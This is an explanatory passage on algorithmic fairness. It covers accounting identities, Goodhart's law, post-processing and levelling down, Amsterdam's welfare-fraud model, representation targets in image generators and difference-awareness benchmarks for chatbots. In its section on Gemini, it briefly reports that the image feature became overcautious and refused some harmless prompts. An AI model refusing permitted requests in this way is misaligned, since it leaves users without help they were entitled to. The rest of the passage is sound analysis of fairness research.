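Choosing among metrics would matter less if a designer could reduce every kind of unfairness a little. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how far this is possible for a score that is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated for the population as a whole but not necessarily within each group. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that:

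weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' shares of positives among people with the same score. The weights are largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). The term in square brackets, which we can call Δ, measures how much more common one group is among the positives than among the negatives.

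The proof tracks the covariance between group and outcome, a measure of how closely the two go together:

1. This covariance equals Var(Y) × Δ, where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome.
2. Because the score is globally calibrated, the covariance also equals the weighted miscalibration plus the covariance between group and score.
3. The covariance between group and score equals the weighted imbalance plus Var(S) × Δ, where Var(S) is the variance of the score.
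4. Weighted imbalance and weighted miscalibration must therefore add up to (Var(Y) − Var(S)) × Δ. For a globally calibrated score, Var(Y) − Var(S) is the MSE.

In the lending example, the lender's original scores differ by group. Suppose the lender instead gives everyone it approves a score of 0.68 and everyone it refuses a score of 0.12, the overall repayment rates of those two sets of people. It still approves the same 820 applicants.

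| | Separate scores for each group | Same scores for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.139 | 0.150 |
| Weighted imbalance | 0.046 | 0 |
| Weighted miscalibration | 0 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.046 | 0.050 |

Using the same scores removes all the imbalance but creates slightly more miscalibration, because the scores are now less accurate. If the MSE had stayed the same, the total of imbalance and miscalibration would have too. The impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because both forms of unfairness can be zero only if their total is zero.

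Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for such scores, because a lower MSE means less total unfairness. In their tests on COMPAS and three other datasets, total unfairness fell as they gave models more information. Existing fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and the total often grew because accuracy fell. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised imbalance and raised λ, imbalance fell but miscalibration and total unfairness rose.

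This is a good reason to look for better information before adjusting a model's outputs, but it doesn't show that a more accurate model is always fairer. The weights come from group sizes and may not match what matters morally. The total is also a net figure, so a disadvantage to one group among people who repay can cancel an advantage among those who default. For outcomes with more than two values, greater accuracy can even increase the total.

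Above all, the identity takes the recorded outcome as given. A tool that perfectly predicted which patients would have high costs would have a total of zero, but it would still pass over sick Black patients who had received little care. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness caused by mismeasured outcomes, and that the identity doesn't determine which division of the total is right.

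### How often metrics disagree

The theorems show that metrics can conflict, but not how often they do in practice. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this using FaceNet and ArcFace, two face recognition models that judge whether two photographs show the same person. He compared false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy across four groups of people. He then calculated a disagreement index, which averages how much each pair of metrics differ in their values for the groups and in how they rank them. A value of 0 means perfect agreement, and there is no fixed maximum. Over a range of cut-offs, the index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that reporting a single metric is not enough.

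The conclusion is reasonable, but this study is weak evidence for it. The groups are not demographic groups, since the dataset has no such labels and Alsayed divided people by the first letter of their names. His results for the four groups at one cut-off also show agreement:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 88% | 6% | 4% |
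| C | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| D | 83% | 10% | 6% |

All three metrics rank A best and D worst. The figures are also inconsistent, because a model with error rates of 5% and 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

A high number is good for accuracy but bad for an error rate, and the index's published formula has no step that reverses one of them. The formula gives 0.91 for this table as it stands, but 0.02 if accuracy is reversed so that a high number is bad for every metric. If Alsayed did not reverse accuracy, much of the disagreement he reports may come from that omission.

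*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight methods for reducing bias to 32 tasks and found that the resulting changes in three common metrics were positively correlated across the 256 results. But all three metrics concern selection rates or error rates. The study's comparison did not include calibration or predictive parity, which are involved in the best-known conflicts between metrics. The earlier health survey, where metrics disagreed about which race the model was biased against, is better evidence of disagreement than the face recognition study. How often metrics disagree probably depends heavily on which ones people compare.

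### Written and unwritten choices

Defenders of formulas can accept all of this and reply that every way of making decisions involves such choices. A doctor who picks patients for extra help also has some idea of need and of how bad it would be to miss someone, but may never state either, whereas a formula has to be written down.

The hospital study supports this reply. Doctors helped decide which patients entered the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. In simulations, the figure was 18.3% when patients with similar scores were chosen at random, and 26.9% when those with the most predicted chronic conditions were chosen from among them. The simulations leave out administrative and personal factors that affected enrolment, but they suggest that the doctors corrected little of the bias.

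Changing the written target was also a much easier way to fix the problem than changing what thousands of doctors look for would have been. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

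But a written choice helps only people who can see and understand it. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the tool's predictions, target and data, and note that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. Jacobs and Wallach argue that stating a dispute about values in mathematical terms can also hide it from the people affected, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Defendants are entitled to discuss what fairness means even if they know no statistics.

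Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits name the stand-ins a system uses, explain why they represent the social goal, and record the alternatives its designers considered. Audits could do the same for cut-offs and penalty weights. If a lender said it would accept up to 500 extra mistakes among 10,000 applicants to close a ten-point gap, more loan applicants could form an opinion than if it reported only that λ = 0.5, which would tell most of them little.

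## What happens when a fairness measure becomes a constraint

A hospital may have chosen its target variable, its groups and how to weigh different errors, and have found a metric that measures fairness well for its diagnostic model. It must still decide whether to build the model to equalise that metric across groups. The metric only describes the gap between them, but if equality becomes a constraint, any way of closing the gap satisfies it, including making the better-served group worse off.

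### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by finding monetary statistics with a stable relationship to it and targeting them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how the relationship usually broke down once a statistic became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

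Sometimes this happens because people game the number. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances queued outside, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

A measure can also fail as a target when nobody cheats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

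M = G + ξ

They ask what happens to the goal G when someone keeps only the options with the highest measure M. If the discrepancy ξ follows a normal distribution, extreme values are very rare, and selecting for higher M keeps improving G, though by less and less. If ξ follows a power law, its distribution has "thick tails", meaning extreme values are much more common. When these tails are thick enough compared with G's, M and G become negatively correlated among the options with the highest M.

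For example, suppose G is always between 0 and 1, and someone considers only options with M above 10. The discrepancy ξ then makes up most of each option's score. If the probability density of ξ is proportional to the inverse fifth power of its size, the average M of these options is 10 + (10 − G)/3. That is 13.3 for options with G = 0 and 13 for options with G = 1, so among the options considered, a higher score is a sign of a slightly worse option.

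Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and they don't show that fairness metrics have thick-tailed discrepancies. They are still a reason to be cautious about software that trains thousands of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap. Fairness constraints can also fail in a simpler way, because lowering the higher of two rates closes the gap just as raising the lower one does.

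### How post-processing equalises error rates

The method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds is called post-processing because it leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards. Suppose a model scores patients for the risk of a disease, and doctors treat everyone above a threshold. The method has three steps:

1. Give each group its own threshold. Lowering a group's threshold finds more of its ill patients but also treats more of its healthy ones.
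2. Draw each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Equalised odds puts all groups at the same point, so fixed thresholds work only where the curves cross. Sometimes they meet only at the ends, where doctors treat everyone or no one.
3. If necessary, randomise. Give a group two thresholds, treat everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and toss a weighted coin for each person in between. This reaches any point on the straight line between two points on the curve.

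Among the points that every group can reach, the method chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. If the model is less accurate for one group at every threshold, the method has to lower accuracy for the other groups to a point that group can reach.

A small example shows what this involves. Suppose the model gives only a yes or a no, and works better for group A than for group B:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
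|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed, per 1,000 ill people | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Treated needlessly, per 1,000 healthy people | 100 | 200 | 200 |

To give A the same rates as B, the hospital keeps a share k of A's predictions, chosen at random. It replaces a share q with automatic positives and the rest with automatic negatives. The two rates then require:

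0.9k + q = 0.7 and 0.1k + q = 0.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8k = 0.5, so k is 62.5% and q is 13.75%. The remaining 23.75% become automatic negatives. Equalised odds now holds exactly, but group B is no better off. In group A, the hospital misses 200 more of every 1,000 ill people and needlessly treats 100 more of every 1,000 healthy ones.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in limiting every group to the performance achieved for the worst-served group, because a decision maker that can't serve A well without serving B well has a reason to collect better data on B. This is plausible for a lender, which loses money when its predictions get worse. It is less plausible for a hospital, because patients in A bear most of the harm until someone improves the model. Weerts and colleagues add that the available data may not predict the outcome well for some groups.

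A better algorithm would probably not avoid the problem. Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared thousands of models on several datasets, and no newer method they tested achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates than post-processing. (Hardt helped invent post-processing.)

Weaker constraints can do less damage. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, which two fixed thresholds can achieve without coin tosses. The hospital could lower B's threshold until it found 90% of B's ill patients, but this would lead to more needless treatment in B.

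However, adding an error constraint to calibration reintroduces randomness. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that calibrated scores are compatible with only one such constraint, such as equal false negative rates, and that any algorithm satisfying both does no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

Suppose half of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. The lender's calibrated scores average 0.8 for repayers in A and 0.7 for repayers in B, while defaulters average 0.2 in both groups. The lender can equalise the repayers' averages by giving a random third of A a score of 0.5, the group's repayment rate. The scores stay calibrated and A's repayers now average 0.7. But the lender has discarded its information about a third of A, and A's defaulters now average 0.3 while B's still average 0.2.

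### Levelling down

Philosophers say that a change levels down when it achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. An old objection to egalitarianism is that it can favour such changes. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many current fairness measures lead developers to level down. Developers can always lower the better-off group's rate, but they usually need new information to raise the worse-off group's rate.

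They don't rule out that levelling down is sometimes justified, but they find that researchers on fair machine learning rarely do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. A developer who publishes only the gap and the overall accuracy hides which group's results got worse and by how much. They also argue that a large gap in missed diagnoses is a good reason to look for its cause, but that choosing the model with the smallest gap can reward a developer for missing more diagnoses in the better-served group.

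Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could reply that the hospital has improved things in one respect, because patients no longer have worse chances of a diagnosis just because they belong to B. This reply is hard to accept as an overall defence, since 200 more ill people in every 1,000 go untreated and the change helps nobody recover. The defence is more plausible when the inequality itself does harm, for instance by marking one group as inferior.

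Studies of real medical images have found the same effect. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods for making these classifiers fairer. The methods that equalised performance across groups did so by making it worse for every group. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than balancing the training data.

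In a later study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on chest X-rays and on images of skin and eyes. Some constraints that corrected the models' reliance on demographic clues closed gaps in error rates between groups on data like the training data, but this advantage did not carry over to images from other sources. A hospital that buys a model certified as having equal error rates may therefore find that the rates are unequal among its own patients.

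### When the constraint fits the cause

Whether a constraint helps depends on why the gap exists. Weerts and colleagues, whose framework traces gaps to unjust circumstances, biased records or the model itself, examine group thresholds and randomisation for each cause:

| Source of the gap | When enforcing equality can help | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust life's bias | The scores are accurate, and the designer knows how far injustice has lowered them | The software equalises rates but ignores what each decision is worth to people |
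| Measurement bias | The bias lowers everyone's score in a group by about the same amount | The records miss some people, and nothing shows which ones |
| Technical bias | Places are scarce, so a rejection in one group opens a place for another | A mistake in one group helps nobody in the other |

Suppose managers rate every woman five points too low. If an employer interviews men who score above 70 and women who score above 65, it holds both to the same real standard. A single threshold would hold women to a higher standard than men, although a common objection to group thresholds is that they judge people by different standards.

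Now suppose a disease often causes no symptoms in one group, so doctors underdiagnose it there. Demographic parity would require them to treat more people in that group. But they have no evidence about which extra people are ill, so many of those they add would suffer side effects without any benefit. This gap comes from measurement bias, as the earlier one did, but demographic parity is a good correction only for the earlier one.

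When a disparity comes from technical bias, changing the decision thresholds cannot make the model more accurate for the group it serves badly. Weerts and colleagues conclude that randomisation then levels down, making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, except when goods are scarce. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, rejecting someone from the advantaged group frees a place for someone from the disadvantaged group, who may have a stronger claim because of past injustice.

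The exception is real, but equalised odds can be a wasteful way to use it. Suppose each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, the employer's model has the same error rates as the hospital's, and there are 190 interviews. Without the constraint, A gets 100 interviews, 90 of them for qualified people, and B gets 90, 70 of them for qualified people. If the employer imposes equalised odds and still fills every place, each group gets 95 interviews, about 71 of them for qualified people. B gains five interviews, but in A about 19 qualified people lose theirs and 14 unqualified people gain one.

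The employer could have moved five interviews directly from A to B. If it had chosen the five at random, only four or five qualified people in A would have lost their interviews, and B would have gained just as much.

Randomisation is also a problem for individuals, because two identical patients can get different decisions and nobody can give the unlucky one a reason. Hardt and colleagues randomise decisions only for people whose scores fall between two thresholds, which seems to limit luck to borderline cases. Weerts and colleagues reply that the thresholds can be any distance apart, and that a poorly calibrated score may not identify the real borderline cases. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts concludes in a report for the Dutch human rights institute that fairness methods can measure a gap but are not enough to demonstrate or prevent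 discrimination.

### Harm that comes later

A fairness constraint can look successful when a decision is made but harm people later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this for loans by examining how a lending policy changes a group's average credit score. In the model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default.

Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. As in the earlier lending example, a default does borrowers twice as much harm as repayment does them good, so a loan raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. Suppose also that the lender, to protect its profits, lends only to people above 80%. Now take a group in which 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance and 200 have a 50% chance:

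| Loans to the group | Who gets them | Expected change in the group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The lender's own choice | +5,250 |
| 200 | Everyone above two thirds | +7,125 |
| 400 | Everyone | −375 |

A constraint that raises the number of loans from 100 to 200 helps the group, because the lender was more cautious than its borrowers' interests required, but raising the number to 400 leaves the group worse off than if it had received no loans. Its members will then have lower scores the next year, and the gap that the constraint closed may reopen wider than before.

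Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed. In their model, a lender that maximises profit never lowers the average, because any loan risky enough to lower a borrower's expected score is also too risky to be profitable. The model covers a single round of lending and measures only credit scores, so it leaves out any benefit borrowers get from spending the money. The result still shows that someone who wants to enforce parity for a group's benefit has to estimate how the additional loans would affect the people who receive them.

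### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, in 2019. The city had good reason to be careful, because a scandal broke that year over a national algorithm that had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and excluded nationality, gender and age from the model. A council of benefit recipients and advocates still opposed the project, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

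The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
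| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

City officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so they chose to equalise the false positive share (second row), which differs from the false positive rate (third row). The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the city would have met its target. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 35% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant who needed none.

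To close the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. On the test data, the two groups then had almost the same false positive share. The share of flags that were wrong became more unequal between them, as the impossibility results would suggest. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, which the city had not tested for.

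From June to August 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November.

Lighthouse Reports could not find out why the bias reversed. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged.

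Some of the change could be due to chance. If half the 1,600 applications came from women and half from men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The evidence would be stronger if the model had wrongly flagged more people. The city ran the analyses itself because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

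The pilot shows that equality on test data is weak evidence of equality in use, though it doesn't prove that reweighting caused the new bias. Similarly, pymetrics checked its hiring models for adverse impact before clients used them, but dozens of positions still showed adverse impact among real applicants.

Stopping the pilot did not remove bias either. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model had in the pilot.

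### When a smaller gap costs little

There is good evidence that closing a gap need not do the serious harm seen in these cases. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied projects in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each, an agency could help or inspect only a limited number of cases. The researchers set separate thresholds for each group to equalise recall (the true positive rate), while keeping the total number of cases the same. The gaps shrank considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy.

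This is less surprising if we look at the people near the cut-off. Suppose a programme moves 50 places from one group to another. If the people who lose a place had a 40% chance of needing help and those who gain one have a 38% chance, the programme can expect to reach one fewer person in need. If those who gain a place had only a 10% chance, it could expect to reach 15 fewer.

The projects also differ from the hospital example in ways that favour the constraint. Places were scarce, so any place one group lost went to another. The researchers equalised one rate rather than two, so they didn't need to randomise. But they judged accuracy by the recorded outcomes, so their finding depends on how reliable those records are.

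The loss of utility therefore depends on the setting and the constraint, and developers can measure it. In the German loan data from an earlier section, enforcing one idea of fairness reduced the lender's utility by about 2%, while enforcing another reduced it by more than 25%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports interventions that reduce discrimination while keeping a system useful. It also reports constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off. An average loss of 1% can hide a large loss for a small group, so a developer should check each group's results before and after applying the constraint.

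### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality requirement with a minimum rate constraint, which sets a rate that every group must reach. The hospital might require its model to find at least 80% of the ill people in every group. Group A, at 90%, already passes, and making A worse would not help B pass. The hospital would have to improve its data on B, use another test for B, lower B's threshold or stop using the model for B.

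Lowering the threshold is the easiest of these, but it also increases false positives. Suppose it raises B's true positive rate from 70% to 80% and its false positive rate from 20% to 35%. If 5% of B have the disease, the hospital finds five more ill people in every 1,000 and treats about 143 more healthy ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the side effects are. The hospital could meet a floor on true positives alone by treating everybody, so it would also need a limit on false positives. There may be no threshold that satisfies both, in which case the model isn't good enough for B.

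In a related approach, minimax fairness, designers choose the model that performs best for its worst-served group. By this criterion alone, leaving A at 90% and lowering it to 70% are equally good, as long as B stays at 70%. Designers can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the model that is best for the other groups.

Floors suit goods that the hospital can provide to everyone, such as an accurate diagnosis, but are less suitable for goods that people compete for. An employer that interviews 95% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women meets an 80% floor, but the women are competing with those men for the same jobs and can reasonably object to the difference.

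## Equal-representation targets in image and language models

A company that runs an image generator or a chatbot can't study each request closely and choose a metric to suit it, as a hospital can for a single decision. The same policy has to cover millions of requests, including those for a surgeon and those for a Viking. If what is fair varies from request to request, a policy that always aims for the same mix of people will sometimes be wrong.

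### Counting who appears

To measure how an image generator represents people, researchers run the same prompt many times, label the people in the images and calculate each group's share. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) did this for four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-source models. They wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, for a total of 8,000 across the four models. Face-analysis software labelled 76.4% of the images as showing men. The share was 77% for the oldest model, 81% for the third and 70% for the newest.

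The software assigns these labels based on appearance, since a generated person has no gender identity. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with the software's labels on 48. With 100 images for each occupation and model, the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, measure skin tone. Their software crops each image to the face and uses the skin's colour to assign it to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. They then compare each group's observed share p with its target share q:

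Alignment error = sum over groups of (p − q)²

Suppose 70% of the people in a set of images have light skin, 20% medium and 10% dark. The error is about 0.21 if the target is a third each, but only 0.015 if the target is 60%, 25% and 15%. The formula can't be used to choose between these targets.

Counting people also misses what they are doing. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, 25.9% of photos from proprietary models were biased. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, where bias also appeared in the order of events and the way stories ended. A comic could show one man and one woman in every panel and still always have the man rescue the woman.

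### Three targets

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research published from 2022 to 2025 and found three targets in use. The first is equal shares for every group, which the paper calls demographic parity, although image generation has no applicants whose selection rates could be compared. The second is shares that match real-world statistics. The third is equal quality, which requires images of each group to be equally realistic and equally faithful to the prompt.

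These targets conflict. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, women are 84% of librarians and 22% of programmers. A generator that depicts women as half of each group meets the first target but misses the second by 34 percentage points for librarians and 28 for programmers. A generator that draws female and male programmers equally well can meet the third target even if it draws only men when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

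Even a target based on real statistics requires someone to choose the statistics. US figures have no single category for "cleaner". Women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models showed 8% to 20% women, which is too low by any of these figures. The choice matters more for "scientist", where the models showed 1% to 18% women. The top of that range is close to the share of women among physicists (about 20%) but 57 points below their share among psychologists (about 75%). The choice of country also matters. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared generated images with German employment statistics, which would be a poor standard for a user in Brazil.

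### Targets without a decision rule

Smith and colleagues distinguish between target fairness, which measures the distance from an ideal, and threshold fairness, which also specifies how much distance is acceptable. They think that a target is enough for exploratory research, but that anyone who claims to have made a model fair also needs a threshold.

A threshold should allow for chance. Suppose a generator shows women half the time on average, and an auditor accepts any sample within five percentage points of 50%. The generator would fail by chance about 27% of the time with a sample of 100 images, but almost never with 1,000.

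Smith and colleagues cite a finding from *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) that only 8 of 43 occupations in generated images were within five points of US workforce figures. They classify this study as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. A five-point band can't be used to judge a model until someone decides how many occupations must fall inside it, but the confusion is understandable because the band looks like a threshold.

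Smith and colleagues also found that researchers do not justify most of their targets. Choosing a 50/50 split assumes that equal shares are fair, and matching the workforce assumes that the current workforce is a good guide to what people should see. Either assumption might be reasonable for a particular use, but Smith and colleagues want researchers to explain why they chose it and what they give up.

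### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google launched an image feature in its Gemini chatbot and stopped it from generating people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the feature's apparent refusal to generate white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

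In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for.

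Google did not publish the instructions or say whether it was aiming for equal shares, so we can't use the episode to evaluate any particular target. It does show that a policy can be sensible for a prompt about a dog walker but absurd for one about a German soldier in 1943, because the prompts imply different facts about who was there. Counting the people in the images would not reveal that difference.

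### When a model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see the Gemini images as a symptom of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would treat all groups the same. A model that ignored group membership could score very well on them.

Their own eight benchmarks have 2,000 questions each. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One descriptive question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. One normative question asks whether a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American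 should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

Wang and colleagues distinguish both kinds from "correlation" tests, which leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The prompt "A photo of a surgeon" seems to belong with the correlation tests, which helps explain why researchers disagree about the target.

They score models on two measures:

Difference awareness = right group singled out / all questions where a group should be

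Contextual awareness = right group singled out / (right group singled out + any group singled out where none should be)

If a model singles out the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the other 1,000, it scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. A model that always singled out the more disadvantaged group might score 1 on the first but only 0.5 on the second. Random guessing scores a third on both.

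Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness tests among the ten models tested in late 2024. They scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased almost always reduced difference awareness. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to single out groups when they shouldn't have.

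A low score on questions about the law shows that a model makes factual errors, but a low score on the normative benchmarks may only show that its answers don't match the values of Wang and colleagues. They hold, for example, that an insulting assumption is worse if it matches a stereotype, so a model that rates two such assumptions as equally harmful can be marked wrong. They accept that people can dispute their normative answers, and let users choose the benchmarks whose values those users share.

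Later models still do badly on some of these questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, asked samples of them in 22 formats, for example with lettered or numbered answers. The ranges show each model's lowest and highest difference awareness:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
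| Which assumption is more harmful | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable, because the format explained a median of 90% of the variation in difference awareness across the models and benchmarks. But the only other source of variation was running the same prompt again, so format can explain nearly all of the variation even when the variation is very small. The ranges show the size of the format's effect, which is small for the legal questions and large for the others.

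Training can also help. *DART* (2026) reports a method that raised accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. But it found that accuracy gains could make a model's explanations more harmful, so the method includes a separate step to repair them.

### The case for equal shares by default

A company that leaves its model alone is still choosing a mix of people. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". With both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, more than 96% of the people looked white. Google's images skewed towards women and OpenAI's towards men. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people rated how stereotyped images were on a scale from 0 to 5. Images from neutral prompts averaged 3.17, much closer to images from stereotyped prompts (3.78) than to images from prompts that reversed the stereotype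 (1.60).

Since some mix is unavoidable, there is a good case for a simple one. Equal shares are easy to state and easy for outsiders to check. Users know what to expect and can ask for something else. Equal shares also work where there are no statistics to match, and Nizam and Davis use them as the fallback for prompts such as "a smiling person". The Gemini episode doesn't count against this proposal, because the proposal covers only unspecified prompts, and a prompt that names an army and a year is specific.

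The argument supports publishing a default more strongly than it supports making that default equal shares, because equal shares depend on the choice of categories. The software that Gupta and Brown used has six racial categories, including separate ones for Asian and Indian people. Equal shares would give those two groups together a third of all images, but a fifth if the software put them in one category.

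It is also unclear which prompts count as unspecified. Women are 87% of US nurses, so if someone asks for pictures of nurses to illustrate an article about the current workforce, showing half of them as men would be misleading. Someone else could use the same prompt for a leaflet that encourages boys to consider nursing, and then an even split might be ideal.

Nizam and Davis therefore let users declare a target, such as equal shares or the statistics for a particular country, and record what they chose. This suits a designer who wants 50 pictures for a brochure, but is less useful to someone who types "a nurse", wants one picture and has no target in mind. Nizam and Davis also acknowledge that users can choose biased targets.

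### Do conditions solve the problem?

A more careful policy might show groups equally unless the prompt names or implies a group. We could even call this a universal principle that models should be accurate where the facts determine who should appear, and show groups equally everywhere else. The same standard of fairness would then produce different mixes of people for different prompts.

This works well for the German soldier, because there are records of who served. But someone has to decide when historical facts should determine how a person is depicted, as they should for a Roman senator in a history textbook but not for one in a school play.

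Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested a rule of this form on the four normative benchmarks. They asked ten models to decide first whether group membership was relevant, and only then to answer. Difference awareness usually rose. They also replaced the model's first decision with the benchmark's correct one, or with its opposite. These are the shares of all questions that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered correctly:

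| | Direct answer | Two steps | Two steps, first one corrected | Two steps, first one reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful assumption | 57% | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| More harmful phrase | 60% | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Affirmative action | 60% | 52% | 86% | 27% |
| Cultural appropriation | 68% | 61% | 82% | 50% |

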